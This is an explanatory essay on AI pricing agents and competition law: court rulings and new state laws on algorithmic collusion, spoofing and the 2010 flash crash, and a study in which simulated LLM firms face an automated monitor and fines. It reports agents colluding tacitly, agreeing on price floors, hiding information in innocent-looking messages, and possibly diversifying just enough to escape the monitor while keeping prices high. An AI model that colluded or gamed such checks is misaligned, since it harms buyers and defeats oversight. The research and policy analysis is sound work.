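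The licences the guests pointed to were agreements, but each was between one hotel and the vendor, and the court held that none restrained a hotel's freedom to price its own rooms. According to the opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, the hotels would "undoubtedly" have broken the law if they had agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations. The court also said software that pools confidential information and shares it among competitors could raise concerns.

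The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger competition enforcement, asked the full court to reconsider. It describes the software as using the hotels' confidential pricing information to make recommendations that raised prices and left rooms empty. That description would fit a program that uses Caesars' bookings only to advise Caesars, as an in-house analyst would, but also one that uses them to advise Wynn. The allegations against RealPage concerned the second kind of use, in which one company's data informs recommendations to its rivals.

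Other courts have disagreed about similar facts. In 2023, a federal court in Tennessee let a group of private cases against RealPage and its customers proceed, but under the "rule of reason", which requires plaintiffs to prove that an arrangement harmed competition on balance. In 2024, a court in Washington State let renters argue that landlords using software from another company, Yardi, had taken part in price-fixing that was illegal "per se", meaning that the renters wouldn't have to prove such harm. In 2026, a court in Illinois again focused on the lack of an agreement, in a case about hotel software from Amadeus. A firm that buys pricing software can therefore face different legal risks depending on which court hears the case.

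In the earlier example, two rival shops buy the same pricing agent, and the two copies settle on a high price. The shops would probably not be liable under the reasoning in *Gibson* if each bought the agent independently and stayed free to override it. The case against them would be stronger if the vendor had promised both shops that the copies would not compete hard with each other.

### New laws in California and New York

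California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk* points out that the law doesn't define competitor data or make an exception for public data. Two florists might therefore be using a common pricing algorithm if they ask the same chatbot to set their prices and each paste in what other florists charge.

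That alone wouldn't make the florists liable. AB 325 prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm only when this is part of an agreement to restrain trade, or when the user or distributor coerces someone else into adopting the recommended price. The ban on coercion is the bigger change, because a vendor could break it without any agreement between its customers. A&O Shearman's *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define coercion, so courts will have to decide, for example, whether software that makes a recommendation tedious to reject is coercive.

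AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case. Plaintiffs have to describe facts that make an agreement plausible, but they don't have to rule out that the firms acted independently. This matters because the best evidence is often in the defendant's files, which a plaintiff can usually demand only after surviving a motion to dismiss. A&O Shearman observes that most California courts already applied this standard, so the effect may be modest. A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for companies that break the state's competition law from $1 million to $6 million per violation and added a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

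Private plaintiffs in California are challenging shared pricing tools. In June 2026, consumers filed a proposed class action against petrol station operators including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP, alleging that the operators used an AI pricing tool to illegally inflate petrol prices (PYMNTS, *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing*, 2026).

New York went further, but only for housing. Under a provision that took effect in December 2025, a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the recommendation of software performing a "coordinating function" has entered an unlawful agreement. Following the software counts as the agreement, so the landlord doesn't need to have agreed anything with another landlord. Because the provision covers recklessness, a landlord who avoids finding out how the software works may still be liable.

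RealPage sued to stop the law. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) calls the law the "Rent Advice Statute", a name that presents the company as an adviser whose speech the constitution protects. On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the provision. She held that rent recommendations are commercial speech even though software generates them, so a law restricting them must reasonably fit its goal. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026), she read the provision as banning a landlord from taking advice from a consultant who had only used software to analyse public rents.

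The ruling is narrow and doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing under the provision. Caproni called it a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026). A separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete, including by licensing software for that purpose, stays in force. The attorney general asked the court to reconsider on October 14, and RealPage had opposed the request by the end of the month.

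New Jersey's law, signed in July 2026, may be easier to defend because it focuses on competitors' nonpublic data and on parallel pricing.

| Law | Who it covers | What it prohibits | Does it cover tools that use only public data? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 325 | All industries | Shared pricing algorithms used in an agreement to restrain trade, or with coercion | Yes | In force |
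| New York, section 340-b(3) | Landlords and property managers | Setting rents on the advice of software with a "coordinating function" | Yes | Attorney general temporarily barred from enforcing it |
| New Jersey, FAIR Act | Landlords and software providers | Buying or providing rent coordination services | Mostly no | Takes effect July 1, 2027 |

All three laws deal with tools that rivals share or data they pool. None of them clearly covers two firms that each train their own program on public prices, which is how collusion arose in the simulations.

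### The British and European authorities

The CMA treats AI agents as a new case under existing law. It acknowledges that agents could in theory learn to coordinate without instruction, and that experiments have shown them hiding information in innocent-looking messages. But it adds that the current reality of agentic AI "may be modest". It advises firms that use language models for pricing to test how the wording of prompts affects the results, and to explicitly ban collusion in their instructions. Testing is sensible, because small changes in a prompt moved prices substantially in Fish and colleagues' experiments. An explicit ban may be less effective if an agent keeps prices high without recognising that as collusion.

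More recently, the authority has focused on protecting consumers. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK on November 24, 2026, the CMA (2026) said that the same consumer protection rules apply to it as to any other product. Those rules prohibit misleading customers, so they are relevant to deception by AI agents, but they don't establish when pricing agents are colluding.

The CMA's open investigation into hotels closely resembles the RealPage case. In February 2026 the CMA began examining whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through STR, a data analytics tool owned by CoStar. It is investigating all four companies but hasn't alleged that any program learned to collude by itself.

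The European Commission addressed pricing algorithms in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices* reports that the Commission has made these algorithms an enforcement priority. But Article 101 still requires an agreement or a concerted practice. In France, the Autorité de la concurrence, the national competition authority, addressed competition in the AI agents sector in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*.

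In the UK, the CMA can avoid this requirement by opening a market investigation, which examines a whole market and can lead to remedies without establishing whether the firms had reached an understanding. The CMA could, for example, tell petrol stations to change their prices only once a day, so that a station that cuts its price keeps the extra customers for longer. But firms don't pay fines for past conduct under this power, so the prospect of an investigation does little to deter collusion.

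### Who could confess

Human cartels usually leave evidence, but the people who have it are the ones who would be punished. A leniency programme gives them a reason to hand it over. In 2016, the European Commission fined Daimler, DAF, Iveco and Volvo/Renault a total of 2.93 billion euros for coordinating truck prices over 14 years. MAN was also in the cartel but paid nothing because it was the first to reveal the cartel. Volvo/Renault got 40% off its fine for cooperating, Daimler 30% and Iveco 10%, while DAF got no cooperation discount.

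The discounts shrink with each confession, so every member has to worry that another will confess first. A company may stop trusting its partners when one gets a new chief executive or a compliance lawyer finds an old email. Authorities also open cases without waiting for a confession. The European Commission starts about half of its current cartel investigations on its own initiative, according to PYMNTS's *Dawn Raids by the European Commission*, partly by using AI tools to look for unusual market patterns.

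Leniency works just as well when people use software to carry out their deal. One of the two poster sellers, GB eye, reported the arrangement and escaped a fine, while the other, Trod, was fined £163,371. Leniency can also work when competitors share a vendor, because the vendor's engineers know what data the program uses and could report it. The CMA recently extended its leniency policy to firms that exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and it offers informants rewards of up to £250,000.

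With independent pricing programs, it is unclear who would have anything to confess. A Q-learning program contains a table of numbers and no record of a deal, and its operator may see only healthy profits. An engineer might run a test and discover that the program punishes price cuts, but the firm would gain little by reporting this. If tacit collusion is lawful, the firm faces no fine to seek immunity from, and reporting would mean giving up profit and inviting lawsuits. The firm may therefore reasonably decide not to run the test.

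Language-model agents can leave better evidence of collusion, because an operator could give an authority written messages like those in which Anthropic's agents agreed on price floors. The agent itself could also report the collusion, as in schemes that extend leniency to algorithms. But agents that match prices only by reading public listings make no agreement that anyone could report.

### Testing what the program does

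The law could judge a suspect pricing program by its behaviour if an authority can run it in a replica of its market, as Calvano and colleagues suggest. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms with certain properties, such as rewarding rivals that keep prices high and punishing those that cut them. An authority would then have to prove how the program behaves, but not that the firms had made an agreement.

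Britain has considered part of this idea. In January 2026, the Department for Business and Trade's *Refining our competition regime* proposed stronger CMA powers to investigate algorithms. The law firm Wiggin says these could include requiring businesses to produce simulated outputs or perform specified demonstrations. With such powers, an authority could force a price cut and watch how the program responds, much as Calvano and colleagues did. But the proposal concerns how the CMA gathers evidence, so a program wouldn't be illegal just because it failed the test.

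To go further, lawmakers would have to decide what counts as failing a test for collusion. A program that lowers its price after a rival does may be punishing the rival or competing with it. Calvano and colleagues' programs were recognisably punishing rivals because they answered even a tiny price cut with a much larger one. A test that looks for this response might miss language models, since Fish and colleagues' agents charged high prices while barely reacting to each other. A test based on the price level would catch them, but it needs a benchmark for competitive prices, and a wrong benchmark could penalise a firm whose prices are high because people like its product.

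A program's behaviour also depends on its competitors. Calvano and colleagues' trained programs colluded far less when paired with new competitors, so a program that colludes in the market could show little sign of it in a laboratory. The authority would have to test the rivals' programs together, and repeat the test when a firm changed its model or prompt.

Lawyers and economists disagree about whether these measures are worthwhile. Nissim Massarano, a competition lawyer on the June panel, was sceptical of requiring firms to build compliance into their code, because of the cost and because outsiders can't see how some models reach decisions. But he favoured testing algorithms for collusive outcomes and having humans review important prices. Karklius saw no strong reason for wholesale reform, because he thought AI makes tacit collusion more complex to analyse but doesn't change its underlying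 economics. He also thought several factors make algorithmic collusion less likely in practice, including the time algorithms may take to converge and human oversight that can disrupt coordination. Convergence time is less of an obstacle for language models, which can set high prices without long training.

In the US, a ban based on behaviour could also face the free-speech objection that RealPage raised in New York. Caproni's ruling concerned software that recommends prices to people. Courts would have to decide whether the same protection covers an agent that sets prices itself, where the only possible speech is the posted price.

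## False orders and sudden crashes in automated stock trading

By 2010, many trades on US exchanges had a computer program on both sides. Regulators have therefore dealt for years with programs that mislead each other or react to each other faster than people can follow. They added most of their current rules after something went wrong.

### How a false order works

An exchange keeps an order book for each share or contract, a public list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is $10.00 and the lowest offer to sell is $10.01. The rest of the book shows how many shares people would buy below $10.00 or sell above $10.01. Trading programs use this information to predict where the price will go. If there are many more sell orders than buy orders, the price is usually more likely to fall.

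Spoofing means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Suppose the order book holds buy orders for 1,000 shares and sell orders for 1,000. A spoofer places a genuine order to buy 200 shares at $9.97, then four false sell orders of 250 shares each at $10.04 to $10.07. The book now shows sell orders for 2,000 shares and buy orders for 1,200. Other programs predict a fall, lower their offers and sell at $9.97. The spoofer buys 200 shares, cancels the false orders and sells at $10.00 once the price recovers. The gain is only $6, but a program can repeat the process a thousand times a day.

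False orders are risky for the spoofer because anyone can trade against them until they are cancelled. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, used software to reduce this risk. According to the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2015), he had an ordinary trading program modified around June 2009 to place four to six very large sell orders at once. As the price moved, the program moved the orders to keep them at least three or four price levels above the lowest sell offer. Other traders could see the orders but could rarely trade against them.

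Each of these orders was a real offer while it lasted, so Sarao deceived people without stating anything false. Honest traders also cancel orders often, for instance when the price has changed, so a cancelled order alone doesn't prove deception.

### The afternoon of May 6, 2010

The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, reconstructed the "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Worry about European debt had already pushed US shares down that day and left fewer orders waiting in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2:30 p.m., its buy orders had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

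At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to a newspaper summary quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Its selling program targeted 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

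That limit was flawed because high volume doesn't always mean many buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts and soon began selling them on, often to each other. Volume rose although few new buyers had arrived. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program with this rule sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 30,000, it sells 2,700. The fund company sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken it more than five hours.

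In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts with each other and with others, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell 1.7% in roughly those seconds and more than 5% over four and a half minutes. Then the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the only place where the contract trades, automatically paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure partly eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover.

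The exchange's pause stopped everyone at once, whereas in the stock market many firms' programs had paused separately, each at its own threshold. This removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving. Some of those orders could be matched only with placeholder offers to buy at a cent, which market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) had posted because they had to quote some price at all times. Some buyers paid as much as $100,000 a share. Most prices had returned to normal by about 3:00. That evening, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades, all at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

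None of this required deception or collusion. Each participant followed a rule that was tolerable on most days. The fund's program used a crude rule, the fast traders limited their holdings, and the firms in the stock market stopped trading when prices looked wrong.

### How much the false orders contributed

The joint report's account of the crash did not mention a spoofer. Five years later, the CFTC charged Sarao with spoofing. In 2016 he admitted that his orders had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the E-mini order book, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). On the day of the crash, his program's orders were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the book. The program changed these orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 of the contracts in them traded, worth less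 than $5 million.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, disagreed with the government about the cause. They examined the day's trading millisecond by millisecond and found it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. Like the joint report, they blamed market conditions combined with a large sale carried out in a disruptive way. Grundfest was a former SEC commissioner (Fortune, 2016).

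Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40 New York time, a minute before the steepest fall began, so the orders could not have pushed the price down directly in the worst minutes. The timing doesn't settle the dispute, because they might have driven buyers away beforehand. According to the CFTC, Sarao used the program on over 400 trading days between 2010 and 2015, and the other days did not end in a comparable crash, which is a better argument against treating the orders as the main cause. A large sale was not enough to cause the crash by itself either, since the market had absorbed two at least as big in the previous year.

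Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant, where many parts interact and a problem in one quickly spreads to the others. This explanation fits the evidence better than blaming a single culprit. Sarao probably made a fragile market somewhat more fragile, and his admission, made in a settlement and never tested at trial, is weak evidence that he did more than that.

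The court ordered him to pay about $38.6 million and permanently banned him from trading in the markets the CFTC oversees. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), he had already spent four months in jail when a judge sentenced him in 2020 to a year of home detention. The judge gave him no more jail time because he had helped prosecutors find other market cheats.

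### The rules that followed

Congress banned spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a law passed mainly in response to the 2008 financial crisis. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Fraud, Spoofing* reports that the first criminal trial under the ban ended in 2015 with the conviction of a trader, Michael Coscia. Authorities could already prosecute price manipulation, and the CFTC accused Sarao of that older offence for his conduct on the day of the crash. The ban made later cases easier because prosecutors no longer had to show that false orders had changed the price.

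They still have to show that the trader meant to cancel the orders when placing them. Sarao's software was good evidence of this because it was designed to keep his orders from being filled. An agent that learned by trial and error that large, short-lived orders are profitable might leave no such evidence, and its operator might never have thought of spoofing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that it may be hard to attribute intent to collude to trading algorithms, and the same difficulty applies to spoofing. An exchange could avoid the question of intent by requiring every order to stand for at least half a second. This would make false orders riskier to place, but honest traders would also get stuck with out-of-date prices.

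Other rules limit the damage regardless of anyone's intent. In June 2010 the SEC approved trading pauses for single stocks, and CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes their terms. The SEC says that in May 2012 it approved price bands to replace these pauses and revised the older circuit breakers that halt the whole market.

| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
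| Single-stock pause (2010) | Price moves 10% within five minutes | All US exchanges stop trading the stock for five minutes |
| Price bands (approved 2012) | Price reaches a limit, typically 5% from its recent average for large companies | No trades outside the limits; a five-minute pause if the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds |
| Market-wide circuit breaker (revised 2012) | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | A 15-minute halt at each of the first two levels; trading ends for the day at the third |

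The single-stock pause started only after a trade at a bad price, so one mistaken trade could halt trading in a stock that was otherwise trading normally. Price bands prevent trades at such prices. If a stock has averaged $40 over the past five minutes, a 5% band runs from $38 to $42. A sell order that would have been matched with a one-cent offer to buy in the flash crash has to wait.

Brokers check orders even earlier. Under the SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, a broker that gives customers direct access to an exchange must automatically reject orders that exceed set credit limits or look like mistakes, such as a quantity with three extra zeros. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists these controls among the improvements of recent years. But the checks cover one customer at a time, and the danger in the mutual fund's sale came from how other programs responded to it.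 The sale itself might well have passed the checks, because the fund could afford it and its program split it into many orders.

Investigators also needed better records. The two agencies published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash, according to the SEC (2010), but the final report took nearly five months. By then, the SEC had proposed a consolidated audit trail, a single database of orders, changes, cancellations and trades across the US stock exchanges. In *The Telltale Trade*, Daly thought regulators could do little to prevent flash crashes beyond the audit trail and the circuit breakers.

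The database took about ten years to build. The SEC adopted the rule requiring it in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016, and brokers began reporting in 2020. The SEC had expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but that figure passed $248 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. A federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement that July. On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking direct control because it had concluded that shared ownership by 29 exchanges and other self-regulating bodies made the system hard to administer (National Law Review, *Letting the CAT in*).

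The audit trail would still not fully explain another flash crash. It covers shares and options but not futures, so it would miss trading in the E-mini, the futures contract in which the 2010 crash began and Sarao placed his orders. Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the SEC also let the trail's operators delete data more than three years old to save money. The CFTC charged Sarao almost five years after the crash. If a similar case in shares took as long, investigators could find that the records had been deleted.

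### August 24, 2015 and March 2020

On August 24, 2015, a worldwide sell-off driven by fears about China's economy tested the price bands. The E-mini had already fallen to its 5% limit before the US stock market opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The New York Stock Exchange opened many stocks late and by hand. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that more than 20% of the companies in the S&P 500 hit lows at least 10% below their previous close in the first 15 minutes of trading.

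The bands then paused many exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like stocks but represent a basket of other investments. Normally, if a fund's share costs $45 and its basket is worth $50, traders buy the fund and sell the basket, which brings the prices together. When some stocks in the basket are paused or haven't opened, traders can't sell them or be sure what they are worth, so they hold back. The fund then falls further and may reach its own limit and pause too. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

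The pauses' share of the damage is less certain. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses in funds occurred because trading volume jumped and firms willing to trade withdrew. On that evidence, the disorder at first caused the pauses, though they could still have prolonged it by keeping buyers out. The exchanges later amended the rules for the bands, including how trading resumes after a pause. The SEC approved one set of changes in January 2017.

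In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on four days: March 9, 12, 16 and 18. Each time the S&P 500 had fallen 7%, and the fall never reached 13%, the next trigger. The halts stopped trading in funds and the stocks they held at the same time, unlike in 2015, when some were halted while others still traded. The index fell further after some of the halts, ending March 16 about 12% down, but investors had good reason to sell, and a 15-minute halt couldn't change that. March 2020 is therefore a better test of whether the halts could operate smoothly than of whether they can stop a crash fueled by the trading programs themselves.

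### Applying the record to AI agents

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues use the flash crash as an example of a runaway feedback loop among agents. They accept later research that high-frequency programs worsened the crash but did not cause it. Their main concern is speed, since competition pushes firms to use agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them. They also worry that trading programs following the same signals may all sell at once, a problem that could grow if a few AI models made the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) suggests that AI agents could exploit such crashes more flexibly than trading algorithms can, or even cause them on purpose. This is still mostly conjecture, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that research on such instability has mainly used simple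 systems in small, abstract games.

Hammond and colleagues propose that regulators could require pauses when a group of agents crosses some threshold, or make the agents return to an earlier strategy. For the most important systems, regulators might control when models update, how much they may learn at a time, or how many agents may interact. A charge like those for driving on congested roads could limit the number of agents. They also want records of how whole groups of agents change, because current documentation usually describes a single model that was frozen before release.

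These measures would be harder to apply outside an exchange. Every E-mini order passes through one exchange, which was able to pause all trading in the contract for five seconds. Agents that send emails, buy goods and run code across many companies' systems have no central point where they could all be stopped. The trading halts of August 2015 suggest that stopping only some of them could do harm. For example, if a supplier's agent is stopped but a factory's purchasing agent is not, the purchasing agent may order the same parts again elsewhere. A regulator would also have to choose a threshold for stopping agents, and no sign that a group of them has started to go wrong is as simple to measure as a 5% fall in a share price.

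Exchanges also control who takes part. Their members need licences, brokers know their customers, and a court could ban Sarao from the market, but almost anyone can start an AI agent. The exchanges were also able to cancel thousands of trades on the evening of the flash crash, whereas nobody can recall a confidential file once an agent has sent it to a stranger. The trading rules are therefore most useful as a model where one company runs all the agents and can stop them together, or where agents deal through a marketplace that can refuse or reverse their transactions.

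## An enforced rulebook tested on simulated firms

A marketplace that handles every sale can punish collusion while it is happening, because it holds the records and controls the payments. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a marketplace with language models as the firms, and compared automatic fines with a written ban on collusion. The fines greatly reduced the pattern of collusion the researchers looked for, while the ban made little difference. It is less clear whether buyers would have been better off.

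### Firms that choose quantities

Firms in a Cournot market choose how much to produce, whereas sellers in the earlier pricing experiments chose their prices. The price depends on the firms' total output. Each firm wants to sell more, but extra output lowers the price of everything it sells. Economists have used this model for crude oil, coal and wholesale electricity.

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, put pairs of identical language models into a market with two firms and two products. The price of each product was

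price = 100 − (total units produced) / 2.

In the main setting, one firm could make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. Under competition, each firm chooses the output that earns it the most given what the other produces. Each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less and 27 of the other, both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If the firms divide the market instead, each makes 60 units of the product that costs it less and none of the other. Both prices rise to 70, and each firm earns 1,800 a round.

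The firms don't need much patience to sustain this arrangement. A firm that cheats by making 20 units of its partner's product earns only 200 more in that round. With C at 1,800, D at 2,000 and N at 1,444, the repeated-game condition gives a threshold of 0.36, compared with 0.5 for two firms that sell the same product and compete on price.

Lin and colleagues' agents could not send each other messages. Each saw up to 15 rounds of market data and the notes it had written to itself, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The game lasted 50 rounds, but the agents didn't know this. (If they had, each would have had a reason to cheat in the last round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the start.)

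In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only seller of one product. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, was about 73% of what it would have been under competition. Under perfect collusion, it would have been 67%. The firms also divided the market when their costs differed only slightly, at 49 and 50. Lin and colleagues note that the FTC treats market division as illegal, but US law requires proof of an agreement, and these agents had no way to discuss one.

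Lin and colleagues think the agents stayed out of each other's markets because they expected retaliation, and one agent did write a note to watch for it. A simpler possible explanation is that the agents followed a hint in their prompt that making very little of a product, or none, might be justified when costs were high. An agent could follow that hint without thinking about its rival.

Dividing a market also doesn't always hurt buyers. Lin and colleagues tested six models in a later version of the study, and many of them divided the market, but only a few held back enough output to harm consumers. In the first version, which used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, the agents often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, according to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. If two firms did this, each favoring a different product, they would sell 85 units of each at a price of 57.5, which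 is lower than under competition.

### The rulebook and the programs that enforce it

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept this market, switched to newer models and added a governance graph, a published, machine-readable rulebook that lists the legal states a firm can be in and what moves it between them. A firm starts as "active" and can move to "warning", "fined" and "suspended". A fined firm can recover through a further state, "credited". The firms themselves see four labels: clear, under review, penalised and rehabilitated.

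Each rule sets out who must do what, when the rule applies and what happens if a firm breaks it. One rule requires firms to choose their quantities independently. If public market data show signs of collusion, an active firm moves to "warning" status.

A program called the Oracle looks for those signs using fixed thresholds, without a language model. It checks whether the firms change their output in the same direction at the same time, and whether their outputs stay unusually similar for several rounds. It also measures how much one firm dominates a product and how much a firm specialises in one product. When the figures cross a threshold, the Oracle opens a case and attaches the evidence.

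A second program, the Controller, applies the penalty. It can make only the moves that the rulebook lists, and only after any required waiting period. It records the evidence, the change of state and the penalty in a log that accepts new entries but no edits. Each entry also includes a digital fingerprint of the rulebook, a code that changes if anyone alters the rules, so an auditor can check which rules applied to a case.

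Neither program overrides a firm's production decisions, except that a suspended firm must produce nothing. Firms can otherwise break the rules and face penalties.

### One firm's path through the rulebook

Suppose a firm whose status is "clear" makes 60 units of product B and none of A, while its rival does the opposite. The Oracle opens a case, and the Controller moves the firm to "warning". The firm's next prompt contains a notice that it is under review. In one run, a firm that received such a notice in round 5 was under review until round 11. The notice listed the kinds of behaviour the Oracle monitored, gave the rival's status and advised the firm to diversify across products.

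If the firm carries on, it is fined. The lowest rate is 35% of the round's profit. On a profit of 1,800, the fine is 630, which leaves the firm with 1,170, less than it would have earned by competing. Repeated violations raise the rate to 75% and then 100%, and every fine is at least 200. The frequency of fines matters as much as their size, because dividing the market earns the firm about 356 more per round than competing. Even a 100% fine has to come about once every five rounds to cancel that gain.

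Fines did not always come that often. In one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm was penalised at the 100% rate in round 25 and had paid about 3,028 in total. Its last fine had come in round 11, yet its notice listed no clean rounds, which made the Controller look stricter than it had recently been.

After two clean rounds in a row, a firm earns a credit that it can use to lower its fine by one level. Its status then becomes "rehabilitated" for a short time. If it stays out of trouble, it returns to "clear", and if the signs of collusion come back, it returns to "review". A firm that persistently coordinates can be suspended, for example for five rounds. In round 23 of another run, a Gemini firm was rehabilitated while its rival was still penalised.

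### A written ban and automatic fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. The first had no rules. In the second, each prompt contained a written ban on coordinating output, dividing products between firms and holding back production to raise prices. The prompt also included a warning that someone might be monitoring the firms, but nothing happened to firms that ignored the ban. The third regime used the enforced rulebook.

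Three of the six model configurations paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself, and the other three paired two of these models with each other. Each configuration had 15 runs under each regime, making 90 runs per regime.

The researchers gave each run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much more concentrated and specialised production was than it would be under competition. Under competition, a firm would put about 64% of its output into its cheaper product. Putting more than about 84% into one product was enough for tier 4.

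| Regime | Mean tier | Tier 3 or 4 | Tier 4 (severe) | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Enforced rulebook | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. If enforcement had no effect, a result this consistent would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The written ban did not reliably lower the mean tier. Under the ban, it fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

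The Controller enforced the rulebook in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. Fines averaged nearly five per run, which means many agents kept showing signs of collusion after the first penalty. The Controller also refused 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. Every round, firms under the rulebook also received an updated notice to diversify, while firms under the written ban saw the same general text. A regime with the notices but no fines would have helped separate the two effects.

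*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) provides some evidence that penalties can work without advice. Garra used DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the pricing market that Fish and colleagues had studied, where the competitive price is about 1.47. With the cautious prompt from that study, the agents charged 1.73 on average. A warning that the market was monitored reduced this to 1.58. A penalty that grew with how much and how long a firm had overcharged reduced it to 1.51. The agents saw the penalty only as lower profits, and their notes showed no clear awareness of a regulator.

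Garra also added a third seller that charged random prices around the old competitive level. The average price fell to 1.33, below the new competitive benchmark of 1.38. But adding a real seller is a much bigger intervention than imposing a penalty, and a price below the benchmark isn't necessarily a good target. The study used one model and seven runs for each combination of prompt and measure, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

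### Competing or avoiding the signs

The Oracle's fines and the collusion tiers depend on largely the same measurements. An agent that learns to avoid the signs of market division will therefore get a good score, whatever buyers pay. The market's formulas make it possible to work out the price and tier for any pair of outputs:

| Each firm's output (cheaper product / other product) | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
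|---|---|---|---|
| 47 / 27 (competition) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| 60 / 0 | 70 | 1,800 | 4 |
| 36 / 24 | 70 | 1,560 | 0 |
| 80 / 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |

If each firm makes 36 units of its cheaper product and 24 of the other, buyers pay the full collusive price of 70, but the run counts as showing no evidence of collusion. Firms with a d of at least about 0.47 could sustain this arrangement. The Oracle also checks for outputs that are too similar, so it might still catch them. But it might not, because the firms' outputs of each product would differ by 12 units, compared with 20 under competition.

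The score can also overstate harm. Firms that make 80 units of one product and 5 of the other fall in the worst tier, even though buyers pay less than under competition. Some of the runs classed as severe may therefore have been good for buyers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report concentration, specialisation and profits, but not prices or consumer surplus. Total profit fell by 16% under the rulebook, which could reflect lower prices, but the fines also reduced profit.

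Some agents may have done only what the rulebook required. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. With two firms, it ranges from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly, and under competition in this market it would be about 0.54. The reported averages imply that it fell from about 0.80 without rules to about 0.63 under the rulebook, just below the limit of 0.65 that a firm must meet to recover its standing. We would expect this from agents that diversify just enough to escape penalties. But results varied widely between runs, and nearly half of those under the rulebook ended in tier 1, fairly close to competition.

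A better test would score the firms on prices, or on signs of collusion not listed in the notices. If the agents have learned to compete, they should do well on those measures too.

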